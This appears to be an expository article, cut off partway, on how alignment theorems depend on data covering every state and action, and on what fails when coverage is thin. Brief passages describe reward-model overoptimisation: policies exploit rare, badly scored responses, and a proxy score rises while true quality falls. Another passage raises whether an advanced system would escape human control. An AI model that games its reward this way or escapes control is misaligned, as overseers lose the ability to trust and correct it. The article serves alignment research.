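# Full-coverage assumptions in AI alignment guarantees and what happens when they fail

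## What a guarantee says about cases missing from the data

A full-coverage assumption requires a machine-learning system's training data to give non-negligible weight to every situation and every choice that could matter. Many theorems about trained systems need some version of this assumption. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, sometimes offer such theorems as grounds for trusting a system. Anyone judging one of these theorems needs to know what it still guarantees where the data are thin.

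### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, a model of successive choices. At each step the process is in some state s. The decision-maker takes an action a and receives a reward R(s, a), and the process moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. In a navigation app, for example, the state is the car's current junction and the time of day, the action is the road the app picks next, and the reward is minus the number of minutes that road takes. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the actions in each state, such as the app's routing rule.

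The return of a trip is the sum of its rewards, usually with discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t for some γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a minute lost three junctions from now counts as 0.73 of a minute lost now. Theorists write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π. Regret is the difference between the best policy's expected return and the learned policy's. Che (2025) calls this quantity suboptimality in *A Tutorial*. Some theorems measure it against a stated comparison policy instead of the best one.

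One more definition does most of the work in what follows. The occupancy of a policy is how often it visits each state-action pair when somebody runs it. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the discounted form,

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}[s_t=s,\,a_t=a].$$

The factor 1 − γ makes the occupancy values sum to one, so occupancy is a probability distribution. J(π) is the average reward under this distribution, divided by 1 − γ. An app that sends everybody down the motorway has zero occupancy on every side street.

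Unlike travel time, helpfulness has no ready-made measure, so developers of language models often fit a reward model, a function that scores responses based on human judgements. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the common method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, a learning algorithm fits a scoring function to the comparisons, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses. The prompt corresponds to the state and the response to the action.

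### Average error, and whose average it is

The basic guarantee of supervised learning applies to a fixed predictor and n examples drawn independently from one distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on the examples is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true error rate. For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, this margin is about 1.4 percentage points, however complicated the inputs are. Jiang and Xie treat this bound as the foundation of everything else in supervised learning.

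But the "true error rate" here is an average over the distribution that produced the examples. Suppose the app's model of travel times is accurate to within a minute on average over last year's trips, nearly all of which used the motorway. The app then starts sending drivers through the old town. Its passengers now care about the average error over old-town streets, which the theorem does not cover.

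A short inequality connects the two averages. Write μ for the data distribution, ν for the distribution of cases that the trained policy produces (its occupancy, say), and e(x) for the model's error on case x. The density ratio of a case is ν(x)/μ(x), its probability under the policy divided by its probability in the data. Let C be the largest density ratio. Then the mean squared error under the policy is at most C times the mean squared error under the data:

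$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}[e^2]=\sum_x \nu(x)\,e(x)^2=\sum_x \frac{\nu(x)}{\mu(x)}\,\mu(x)\,e(x)^2$$

$$\le\; \max_x\frac{\nu(x)}{\mu(x)}\,\sum_x \mu(x)\,e(x)^2 \;=\; C\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[e^2].$$

Jiang and Xie also state the result for other powers of the error. C is a coverage coefficient, known as the concentrability coefficient in the literature on learning from fixed data.

The inequality also bounds the error in returns. If a policy collects reward over many steps, the reward model's error in estimating its return is the average of e under the policy's occupancy, divided by 1 − γ. An average is never larger in size than the root mean square, so the error is at most √(C · E_μ[e²])/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the bound by 100, which is one reason a small C matters so much in long tasks.

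Full coverage is attractive because it bounds C for every policy at once. If each state-action pair has probability at least p in the data, no policy can have a density ratio above 1/p. But p cannot exceed one divided by the number of pairs, so even perfectly uniform data on a million pairs allow a ratio of a million, for a policy that keeps returning to a single pair. Che makes this point about the board game Go, where almost every pair is reachable by some policy. Uniform data would satisfy the assumption there, but nobody could collect enough data.

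### An action with one example in a thousand

For example, a decision might have two actions, A and B, with A making up 99.9% of the data and B the other 0.1%. The reward model might assign exactly the right reward to A and a badly wrong one to B.

| Action | Share of data | True reward | Model's score | Squared error | Share under trained policy | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
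| B | 0.001 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

The model's mean squared error on the data is 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.001, which most developers would be happy with. The policy that maximises the model's score always picks B. It earns 0 where it could have earned 0.5, so its regret is 0.5. Under this policy the mean squared error is 1, which equals the inequality's upper bound of 1,000 × 0.001 because all of the error is on the action with the largest density ratio. C therefore can't be replaced with anything smaller in general. For the inequality to guarantee an error below 0.01 under this policy, the error on the data would have to be below 0.00001.

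If the model is instead right about B and wrong about A by 0.0316, its mean squared error on the data is again 0.001, but the policy picks A and loses nothing. Mean squared error alone therefore cannot distinguish the harmless model from the harmful one. The same problem affects attempts to certify a reward model by measuring its distance from the true reward (see "Checking a reward by its distance from the true one").

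It helps to see where the regret comes from. Write r for the true reward and r̂ for the model's score. Then

$$r(A)-r(B)=[r(A)-\hat r(A)]+[\hat r(A)-\hat r(B)]+[\hat r(B)-r(B)] = 0-0.5+1.$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because the policy chose B for its higher score. Regret is therefore at most the model's underestimate of the best action plus its overestimate of the chosen one. Here the regret comes entirely from the overestimate. Pessimism, which means ranking policies by a lower confidence bound, targets that term (see "Choosing a policy the data can vouch for").

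If the data contain no examples of B, the mean squared error falls to 0, which looks like an improvement. But the density ratio of B becomes 1/0, which Jiang and Xie treat as infinite by convention. (They treat 0/0 as 0, so a case missing from the data does not affect the bound if the policy never visits it either.) The right-hand side is then infinity times zero, which gives no bound, and ten billion more examples of A would not change this. The score of B depends entirely on how the learning algorithm fills gaps in the data. Many algorithms use regularisation, which favours simple or small values to keep a model from fitting noise. Where data are scarce, this can pull estimates towards zero. Every true reward in the navigation app is negative, so a road with an estimate near zero appears to take almost no time.

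### Rare, absent and unobtainable cases

A case that is rare in the data, like B at 0.1%, has a large but finite density ratio, so more data of the same kind helps. Ten thousand examples would include about ten of B, and a learner flexible enough to use them would soon learn that B is worth nothing.

Rare cases also cause trouble when the distribution doesn't shift. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that safety evaluations of language models typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. If a failure occurs on one query in a million, a test of a thousand queries has about a 0.1% chance of exposing it, while a billion queries produce it about a thousand times. The density ratio is 1 throughout and the average failure rate is tiny, but that average is the wrong quantity to bound if a single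 failure would be catastrophic.

A case is absent when the sample contains no example of it, although someone could collect one. This can happen by chance, and a sample of 1,000 from the A/B data has a 37% chance of missing B. It can also happen through habit, as when no driver in the logs ever turned into a certain lane, though the lane was open all year. More logs from the same drivers would then add nothing, so someone has to drive down the lane to collect an example.

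Finally, the data cannot contain some cases, because they are forbidden, too dangerous or still in the future. The app's logs contain no crossings of a bridge that opens next spring. Epidemiologists know this problem well because they often estimate a treatment's effect from records of who happened to receive it. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) gives the example of penicillin for patients who are allergic to it. Doctors prescribe it to these patients only by mistake, so the records contain almost no evidence of its effect on them.

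An empty cell in a table does not show which of these problems produced it. Zivich and colleagues give a small table in which one group has 15 people who received a treatment and nobody who went untreated. The table fits a population where such people cannot go untreated. It also fits one where each of them has a 1% chance of going untreated, because a sample of 15 would then include no untreated people about 86% of the time. A larger sample would eventually fill the cell only if that 1% chance exists. Only background knowledge can settle which population the table came from.

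A statistical model can still estimate a value for the empty cell by extending a pattern from the cells that have data. Zivich and colleagues stress that this requires a further assumption, that the model can express the true pattern. A guarantee that holds under zero coverage in this way depends on that assumption, which needs its own justification.

In AI safety, the cases that cannot be collected as data are often the ones that matter most. The philosopher Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". The only direct way to find out whether an advanced system would turn down a real chance to escape human control is to give it that chance, and a bad result cannot be undone. Other cases cannot be observed yet, such as how a system would act if its own intelligence had improved substantially. Carlsmith does not rule out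 confidence in such cases. He is sure that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, though the friend has never had it, and he notes that engineers landed people on the moon on the first try. This seems right, but in both examples the confidence comes from understanding how the person or the machine works, which a bound on average error does not provide.

An agent also cannot always make up for missing data by trying everything. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, observe that most algorithms with formal regret guarantees in effect try all possible behaviours, which is acceptable only if every error can be corrected later. Their "Heaven or Hell" problem has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without further assumptions or outside help, an agent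 cannot tell the actions apart before trying one, and a wrong choice is permanent. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) shows, roughly, that where destruction is repeatedly possible, an agent that explores enough to become optimal in the long run ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

Optimisation makes a trained policy likely to find a badly scored case like B. Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and an unbiased estimate of each has a standard error of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so whoever picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Uneven coverage makes it worse, because the standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number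 of examples. In a sample with 9,990 noisy ratings of A and ten of B, the estimate for B is about 32 times as uncertain as the estimate for A. If there are many options like B, the top score will usually belong to one whose few ratings happened to be too high.

Noise is not the only source. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated the assignment of refugees to cities and built the simulation so that no assignment rule could beat random placement. A standard method chose placements with a predictive model and judged them by a model's predictions too. It reported employment gains of around 60%. They also constructed examples in which the predictive model is accurate on held-out data and stable, and the evaluation uses a separate sample, yet the false gain can be as large as one likes. The cause is a bias that stays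 small on the historical distribution and grows on the distribution that the new policy creates. (Refugee matching itself may well work: one of the groups whose estimates they criticised has since established gains with a method that needs no predictive model.)

The same effect can occur in reward models for language models. Liu and colleagues note that a policy trained against a reward model may move towards responses that were rare or missing in the annotators' comparisons, so accuracy on held-out comparisons does not show that the scores are reliable for those responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the difference in the reward model's accuracy between the comparison data and the policy's responses the reward-model generalization gap.

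*Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows how this can develop during training. The experiment rewarded a language model for meeting written grading criteria on medical questions, and tracked both a proxy score and a "gold" score that stands for true quality on questions outside the training set. Both scores rose for about 240 steps. The gold score then peaked at 31.2% and declined, while the proxy kept rising to 72%. In a parallel run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The early gains in the gold score fit the inequality, because C depends on both the data and the policy. It can start near 1 and grow with each step that moves the policy further from the responses people judged.

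## How to find the coverage assumption in a theorem

Few theorems name coverage as an assumption. It may instead be implied by a condition on learning rates, a constant or a technical term such as "ergodic". Readers can usually find it by asking five questions.

1. Which distribution generated the data, and which one is the conclusion about? If they are the same, as in the basic guarantee of supervised learning, the theorem needs no coverage assumption, but it also gives no assurance about a policy that changes the distribution. If they differ, something has to connect them, usually a density ratio.

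2. Do the words "for all states and actions", or the symbol ∀, appear? In a conclusion they promise accuracy on every pair, which takes data on every pair unless the problem has some further structure. In a hypothesis they can belong to a condition that seems to have nothing to do with data.

3. Is the error a maximum or a weighted average? A bound on the largest error holds under any policy, but a learner normally needs data everywhere to achieve it. A bound on an average error is easier to achieve and needs a density ratio before it applies to a new policy. (In the example with actions A and B, the average squared error was 0.001 and the largest was 1.) Jiang and Xie point out that the classical theory of Markov decision processes works with maximum errors, whereas regression on data controls only an average. Coverage coefficients bridge that gap.

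4. Do the constants contain the number of states, or one divided by a smallest probability? The second quantity is never smaller than the number of cases. "Constant" here means only that the quantity does not change with the sample size, and statements about what happens with unlimited data leave it out altogether.

5. Does some policy or distribution need full support, or does every state have to be reachable? Authors write this as π(a|s) > 0, or call it overlap, positivity, irreducibility or exploratory data.

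The number of states in a bound needs careful interpretation, because it can appear simply when there are more values to estimate. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, proposes reading most sample-size bounds as a product of factors, one for coverage and another for the complexity of the problem. For a learner that explores by itself, Steier sets the coverage factor to 1 and counts the number of state-action pairs as complexity. Such a learner still has to visit the pairs, so a factor of 1 means that it collects its own coverage as it goes. This does not help someone with a fixed dataset or a system that cannot safely explore.

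### Q-learning and untried actions

Q-learning is an algorithm that learns from experience how good each action is in each state. The Q-value of a state-action pair is the expected return from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. In the tabular version, the learner stores one estimate Q(s, a) for each pair. After it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it changes a single entry:

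$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\bigl[r+\gamma\max_{b}Q(s',b)\bigr].$$

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far the entry moves towards the new evidence.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that if rewards are bounded, every entry converges to its true value with probability 1, provided that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\alpha_i(s,a)=\infty \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\alpha_i(s,a)^2<\infty \quad\text{for all } s,a,$$

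where α_i(s, a) is the learning rate at the i-th update of that pair. This looks like a rule for choosing learning rates. But each rate is below 1, so finitely many updates can only give a finite sum. The first condition therefore holds only if the learner updates every state-action pair infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan say this just before the theorem, and call it the most important condition implicit in the result.

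The update rule shows why the condition is there. After k updates, the initial guess for an entry still has weight (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − α_k) in the estimate. With rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …, this weight equals 1/(k + 1), so the guess still accounts for 1/11 of the estimate after ten updates. If a pair is never updated, its estimate stays at the initial guess.

An untried action can also make the values of well-tested actions wrong, because the update takes a maximum over all actions in the next state. Suppose the navigation app starts with every Q-value at 0. A road to junction Y takes 10 minutes. From Y, the motorway takes 20 minutes to the destination and a lane takes 60, but nobody has ever driven the lane, so its Q-value is still 0. With γ = 0.9, the road to Y should have the value −10 + 0.9 × (−20) = −28. The app instead computes −10 + 0.9 × 0 = −10, however many times drivers have used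 that road. A direct route taking 15 minutes, with a value of −15, then looks worse than going through Y, although it is much better. This is why the condition covers all actions and not only the good ones.

Watkins and Dayan add that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under weaker conditions. This is true for a table, because the entry for one road carries no information about any other. A neural network carries information from one state-action pair to another, but their theorem doesn't cover it, and they note that Q-learning may not converge correctly without a table.

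"Infinitely often" is no use to someone with a finite dataset. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, present the current finite-sample version. A fixed policy gathers one long sequence of experience, and μ_min is the long-run share of steps that goes to the least-visited state-action pair. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. To bring every Q-value within ε of the truth with high probability, the algorithm needs about

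$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}+\frac{t_{\mathrm{mix}}}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)}$$

steps, ignoring logarithmic factors and a fixed multiplier. The mixing time t_mix is roughly how long the process takes to forget where it started.

Several of the five questions now point to the same assumption, that the policy visits every state-action pair. The error is a maximum over all states and actions, and the constant contains one over the smallest visit probability, μ_min. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the first term is a million divided by μ_min. If the policy visits 1,000 pairs equally often, that term is a billion steps. If one of those pairs receives only one step in a million, the term rises to a trillion, even if that pair represents a road no sensible driver would take. If the policy never takes some action, μ_min is 0 and no amount of data is enough.

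A better proof would not remove this factor. Chen and colleagues cite a matching lower bound for the algorithm, and *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2020) describes the dependence on 1/μ_min as unimprovable in general. However, μ_min is a poor measure of how useful a dataset is. *The Efficacy of Pessimism in Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2022) gives the example of an expert who already knows which actions are nearly optimal. The expert's data may be very informative about good behaviour but omit the bad actions entirely, and a bound based on μ_min does not reflect how informative the data is. A different algorithm can make use of such data (see "Choosing a policy the data can vouch for").

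The finite-sample theorem formally assumes that the sequence of state-action pairs is "uniformly ergodic", which means that it settles into the same long-run distribution at a geometric rate from any starting point. Someone who doesn't know the term could easily miss its connection to coverage. The assumption is still standard. *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes it too, and gives sufficient coverage of the states and actions as the reason.

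Chen and colleagues mention that the proof doesn't need mixing if the sequence has a finite cover time. This still assumes coverage, because any stretch of experience longer than the cover time has, by definition, at least a 50% chance of including every state-action pair. Coverage is also still required when the learner has a simulator that can produce a sample from any pair on request. The learner requests samples from all the pairs, so the number of pairs takes the place of 1/μ_min. For a real system, the simulator then has to be accurate even in states that nobody has observed.

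### Importance sampling over many steps

Importance sampling estimates the return of one policy from data that another policy collected, without learning any values. Call the policy under evaluation π and the logging policy, which collected the data, π_D. For each logged sequence of H steps, the method multiplies the observed return by a weight:

$$w=\frac{\pi(a_0\mid s_0)}{\pi_D(a_0\mid s_0)}\times\frac{\pi(a_1\mid s_1)}{\pi_D(a_1\mid s_1)}\times\cdots\times\frac{\pi(a_{H-1}\mid s_{H-1})}{\pi_D(a_{H-1}\mid s_{H-1})}.$$

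The weight is the probability of the whole sequence under π divided by its probability under π_D. The environment's transition probabilities appear in both and cancel, so the calculation doesn't require them. Averaging over the logged sequences gives an unbiased estimate of J(π), as long as π_D has some chance of taking every action that π might take in the same state.

This support condition is weaker than the one for Q-learning, since the logging policy need not take actions that π never takes. It also needs no separate clause about states, because if the logging policy can take each of π's actions, it can reach every state π reaches.

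The difficulty is in the error bound. If the ratio π(a|s)/π_D(a|s) is never above C_A, the weight can be as large as C_A multiplied by itself H times. Jiang and Xie show that with n logged sequences the error is at most of order

$$V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{(C_A)^H\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ, where V_max is the largest possible return. The estimate converges to the truth as n grows, so a theorem about unlimited data would look reassuring. The exponential factor shows up only in the finite-sample version.

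Jiang and Xie illustrate the problem with an environment that has one state and two actions. The logging policy chooses between the actions with a fair coin, and the policy under evaluation always takes the first. If the first action earns 1, the second earns 0, and each sequence lasts 20 steps without discounting, the true return is 20. When the coin chooses the first action all 20 times, the ratio is 2 at each step and the weight of the sequence is 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. The weight of every other sequence is 0.

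With 10,000 logged sequences, there is about a 99% chance that none of them consists entirely of first actions, in which case the estimated return is exactly 0. If the log contains one such sequence, the estimate is about 2,097. The average over all possible logs is 20, which matches the theory, but no single log gives an estimate close to 20.

The same log contains 200,000 individual steps, and about half of them record the reward of the first action. The policy under evaluation always takes the first action, which accounts for half of the data, so the density ratio between occupancies is 1/0.5 = 2. Weighting each of these steps by this ratio gives an estimate of 20 with a standard error of about 0.04.

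| Unit that receives a weight | Largest ratio | Typical estimate from 10,000 sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Whole 20-step sequence | 1,048,576 | 0 |
| Single state-action pair | 2 | about 20 |

The difference comes from the Markov property. All of the million or so possible action sequences pass through the same state, so an action's reward does not depend on the actions before it. Importance sampling over whole sequences does not use this independence. That is a large disadvantage, but it also lets the method work when the data do not record the full state.

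Liu, Tang and colleagues named the problem in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) and developed a way to estimate density ratios between states instead of multiplying ratios along a sequence. In one of their examples, the states form a ring, and the logging policy tends to move clockwise while the policy under evaluation tends to move anticlockwise. Whole sequences from the two policies look very different, but in the long run both policies visit each state equally often, so the state ratio is 1 and only the ratio for the current action remains.

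Their method still needs coverage. The theorems that identify the correct ratios assume that the logging policy's long-run probability is positive at every state (d_{π₀}(s) > 0, ∀s). The ratio needs this only at states the evaluated policy visits, so the assumption is stronger than its purpose requires. Moving from sequences to states removes the exponential factor here, but it adds a "for all states" condition that importance sampling did not have.

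The move is not always an improvement. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) compares three estimators: the whole-sequence estimator above, one with state-action weights, and a per-decision version from *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000), which weights each reward only by the ratios up to that point. Under mild assumptions, the variance of the whole-sequence estimator grows exponentially with the horizon, while in some cases the variance of either alternative grows only with the square of the horizon. But in one two-step example, the whole-sequence estimator had the lowest variance, at 0.23, and state-action weights had the highest, at 0.32, even with the exact ratios. All three methods need finite action ratios.

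The exponential factor is harmless if the two policies are close enough. If the ratio is at most 1.05 at each step, the weight is at most 2.7 after 20 steps but can reach about 40 billion after 500. A language model produces its response one token, or word fragment, at a time, and a response can easily contain 500 tokens, so even a small change per token can make whole responses hard to evaluate from old data.

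### Overlap when there are many covariates

Estimating a treatment's effect from medical records, as in the penicillin example, is a one-step version of the same problem. The covariates x are each person's recorded characteristics, such as age and blood pressure, and correspond to the state. The propensity score e(x) is the probability that a person with covariates x receives the treatment. Overlap means that e(x) is strictly between 0 and 1 for everybody. Many estimators need strict overlap, which means that e(x) stays between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above 0. With η = 0.1, no person's weight, 1/e(x) or 1/(1 − e(x)), exceeds 10.

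Researchers include many covariates because they also need unconfoundedness, which means that among people with the same covariates, treatment is as good as random. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that including many covariates makes overlap harder to satisfy, because the more someone knows about a patient, the easier it is to predict which treatment the doctor chose.

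Small differences between treated and untreated patients can violate strict overlap. Suppose half of the patients receive the treatment, and each of p independent yes/no covariates is "yes" for 55% of treated patients and 45% of untreated ones. For a patient with "yes" on all p covariates, the odds of treatment are (55/45)^p. With 10 covariates the propensity score is 0.88, and with 11 it passes 0.9, so strict overlap with η = 0.1 fails. The ratios multiply across covariates just as action ratios multiply over time.

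The general theorem does not need yes/no covariates. When half of the population receives treatment, strict overlap implies

$$\frac1p\sum_{k=1}^{p}\bigl|\text{difference in means of covariate }k\bigr|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{p}}\;\sqrt{\frac{1}{\eta(1-\eta)}-4},$$

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix in either group, a measure of how strongly the covariates vary together. For η = 0.1 the last factor is 2.67. If the covariates are independent with variance 1, then λ = 1, and the average difference between treated and untreated people can be at most 0.27 with 100 covariates and 0.08 with 1,000. Real treated and untreated groups are seldom that similar. The bound is also generous: in the yes/no example it rules out strict overlap only from 177 covariates onwards, long after overlap has actually failed.

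The result assumes that η stays fixed as the number of covariates, p, grows. The bound shrinks towards zero only if λ grows more slowly than p, as it does when the covariates are independent. If a few underlying factors drive nearly all the variation, λ can grow as fast as p, and large average differences remain possible. The theorem describes the whole population, so a larger sample doesn't help.

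Strict overlap also means that no classifier can predict treatment from the covariates with accuracy above 1 − η, which gives a simple check on logged decisions. If a classifier predicts the logged action from the state with 99% accuracy on the whole population, strict overlap with η = 0.1 cannot hold.

The usual reply is that real problems have structure, so overlap is needed only in the few covariates, or the one hidden factor, that treatment depends on. But D'Amour and colleagues point out that unconfoundedness then has to hold given only those variables, which may not be plausible. Another option is to make an assumption about outcomes, such as that the treatment has the same effect on everybody. Researchers can then estimate the effect where overlap holds and apply it elsewhere, again using an assumption to fill an empty cell.

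Researchers can also drop the people with extreme propensity scores, but the estimate then applies only to the people who remain. That may be a small group. If the best classifier predicts treatment with 99% accuracy, at most 10% of the population can have scores between 0.1 and 0.9. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that it may be better to remove covariate information that predicts treatment but isn't needed for unconfoundedness. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) also treats the choice of covariates as a trade-off between unconfoundedness and overlap.

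Developers who control their own logging policy can ensure overlap more easily than people working with old medical records. If the app takes each of two roads with probability at least 0.1 in every state, strict overlap holds for any number of covariates. Jiang and Xie note that operators of one-step decision systems often add a little random exploration for this purpose. However, over 20 successive decisions, ratios of up to 10 at each step can still multiply to a weight of 10²⁰.

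### Where the assumption sits in other results

| Result | Where to look for coverage | Discussed under |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-iteration, which learns values from fixed data by repeated regression | The concentrability coefficient, at its largest over all candidate policies | "Learning from fixed data when every policy must be covered" |
| Pessimistic policy choice | The density ratio of one comparison policy | "Choosing a policy the data can vouch for" |
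| Identification of a reward from behaviour or preferences | The premise that the observer knows the behaviour in every state, or the preference in every comparison | "When behaviour or preferences determine a reward" |
| Inverse reinforcement learning from fixed demonstrations | The definition of the feasible reward set, which can involve actions absent from the demonstrations | "Inferring a reward from a fixed set of demonstrations" |
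| EPIC, a distance between reward functions | The constant K in its regret bound | "Checking a reward by its distance from the true one" |
| Direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model | The support of the reference policy and of the compared responses | "Preference training of language models" |
| A penalty on divergence from the reference policy | The support of the reference policy | "Keeping the trained policy close to its data" |
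| Exploration to collect missing cases | A condition that some policy can reach each relevant state | "Measuring coverage and collecting what is missing" |

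## Learning from fixed data when every policy must be covered

Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy from a fixed dataset, without trying out actions during training. Developers use it where experiments are slow, expensive or dangerous, as in medicine and driving. The dataset is a list of transitions, each recording a state, an action, the reward and the next state. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) lists two classical requirements for a guarantee. The data must cover the states that each candidate policy would visit, called all-policy coverage or all-policy concentrability, and the class of value functions must be "Bellman-complete", a condition explained below. The coverage requirement includes even policies that nobody would want to run because of how errors in value estimates turn into errors in returns.

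### From Bellman error to an error in the return

Write Q^π(s, a) for the expected return from taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards, and let f be a guess at this function. The Bellman operator replaces the guess with one step of real reward plus the guess at the next step:

$$(\mathcal T^{\pi}f)(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[f(s',a')],$$

where s′ is the next state and π chooses a′. Only the true Q^π stays the same under this operation. The Bellman error, f − T^π f, measures how badly a guess disagrees with itself from one step to the next.

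Suppose a policy in the navigation app takes the 10-minute road to junction Y and then the 60-minute lane. The app wrongly estimates the lane's value as −20 and therefore the road's value as −28. With γ = 0.9, the Bellman error on the road is −28 − (−10 + 0.9 × (−20)) = 0, because the two estimates are consistent. The error on the lane, where the trip ends, is −20 − (−60) = 40.

Write J_f(π) for the return that f predicts from the start. Jiang and Xie show that it differs from the true return by exactly the average Bellman error under the policy's occupancy, divided by 1 − γ:

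$$J_f(\pi)=J(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d^{\pi}(s,a)\,\bigl[f(s,a)-(\mathcal T^{\pi}f)(s,a)\bigr].$$

The lane has occupancy 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the average Bellman error is 0.09 × 40 = 3.6, and dividing by 0.1 gives 36. Direct calculation gives the same result, since the app predicts −28 and the true return is −10 + 0.9 × (−60) = −64, a difference of 36.

The proof starts from the Bellman error at step t, which is on average f(now) − reward − γf(next). Multiplying by γ^t and summing over the steps cancels each f(next) against the f(now) of the following step. This leaves f at the start minus the discounted rewards, which averages J_f(π) − J(π). The result is known as Bellman-error telescoping because of this cancellation.

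The average in the identity uses the policy's own occupancy, so errors in places the policy never goes do no harm. A dataset, however, can only show the error under the data distribution μ. The density-ratio inequality converts one into the other:

$$|J_f(\pi)-J(\pi)|\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{C_\pi\;\mathbb E_\mu[(f-\mathcal T^{\pi}f)^2]},\qquad C_\pi=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

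Unlike importance sampling, this needs coverage of single state-action pairs and not of whole sequences.

### Bellman completeness

The Bellman error is hard to measure from data when transitions are random. Suppose a road leads with equal probability to a junction worth −10 or to one worth −30. Even a perfect f will differ from the observed reward plus 0.9 times the next value by 9 on every trip, an average squared difference of 81, although its Bellman error is zero. Such noise is harmless in ordinary regression because it is the same for every candidate, but here it depends on f, so a wrong function that gives both junctions the same value avoids the penalty.

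The standard remedy is to fit a second function to the observed targets and subtract its remaining error. This works only if the class used for the second fit contains T^π f for every candidate f. When both fits use the same class, this condition is called Bellman completeness, which means that applying T^π to any function in the class gives a function in the class. Realisability, the usual assumption in supervised learning, is weaker and requires only that the class contain the correct function.

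Realisability isn't enough for fitted Q-iteration. In each round, the algorithm computes the reward plus γ times the best current value at the next state, then fits a new function to the results. Suppose there are two states and one action. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and all rewards are 0. The class contains functions with value θ in state 1 and 2θ in state 2, so θ = 0 gives the true values. With equal data on both states, the regression targets are both 2γθ, and the least-squares fit gives a new θ equal to 1.2γ times the old one. At γ = 0.9, the error grows by 8% per round and is about 2,200 times as large after 100 rounds. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published an example of this kind in 1996, and Jiang and Xie stress that the failure persists even with infinite data. It occurs despite nearly perfect coverage because the update produces equal values for the two states,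 which no function in the class can match unless θ is 0.

A class containing only θ = 0 would have been complete. Adding functions to a class can destroy completeness, though it never destroys realisability, so using a larger neural network does not reliably achieve completeness.

### Why the data must cover the learned policy

With completeness, Jiang and Xie bound the error in a policy's estimated return by a multiple of

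$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where n is the number of transitions and |F| the number of functions in the class. The learner does not want to evaluate one given policy, though. It wants to find a good one, usually by taking the action with the highest estimated value in each state. Call the resulting policy π_f and the best policy π\*, and let T be the Bellman operator that assumes the best next action. Then

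$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_f)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Bigl(\mathbb E_{d^{\pi^*}}[\mathcal Tf-f]+\mathbb E_{d^{\pi_f}}[f-\mathcal Tf]\Bigr).$$

Regret is at most the underestimates along the best policy's path plus the overestimates along the learned policy's path, as in the one-step example with actions A and B.

It is reasonable to ask for data on the best policy, since nobody can expect to learn good behaviour from records that omit it. Coverage of π_f is a stranger demand. The learned policy depends on f, which depends on the random sample, so nobody knows before the data arrive which states it will visit. A theorem stated in advance has to allow for every policy the learner might produce. The result is a regret bound with the worst coefficient in it:

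$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\bigl(\max_{\pi\in\Pi}C_\pi\bigr)\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here Π is the set of candidate policies, π̂ is the one the learner picks, and ≲ leaves out a fixed multiplier.

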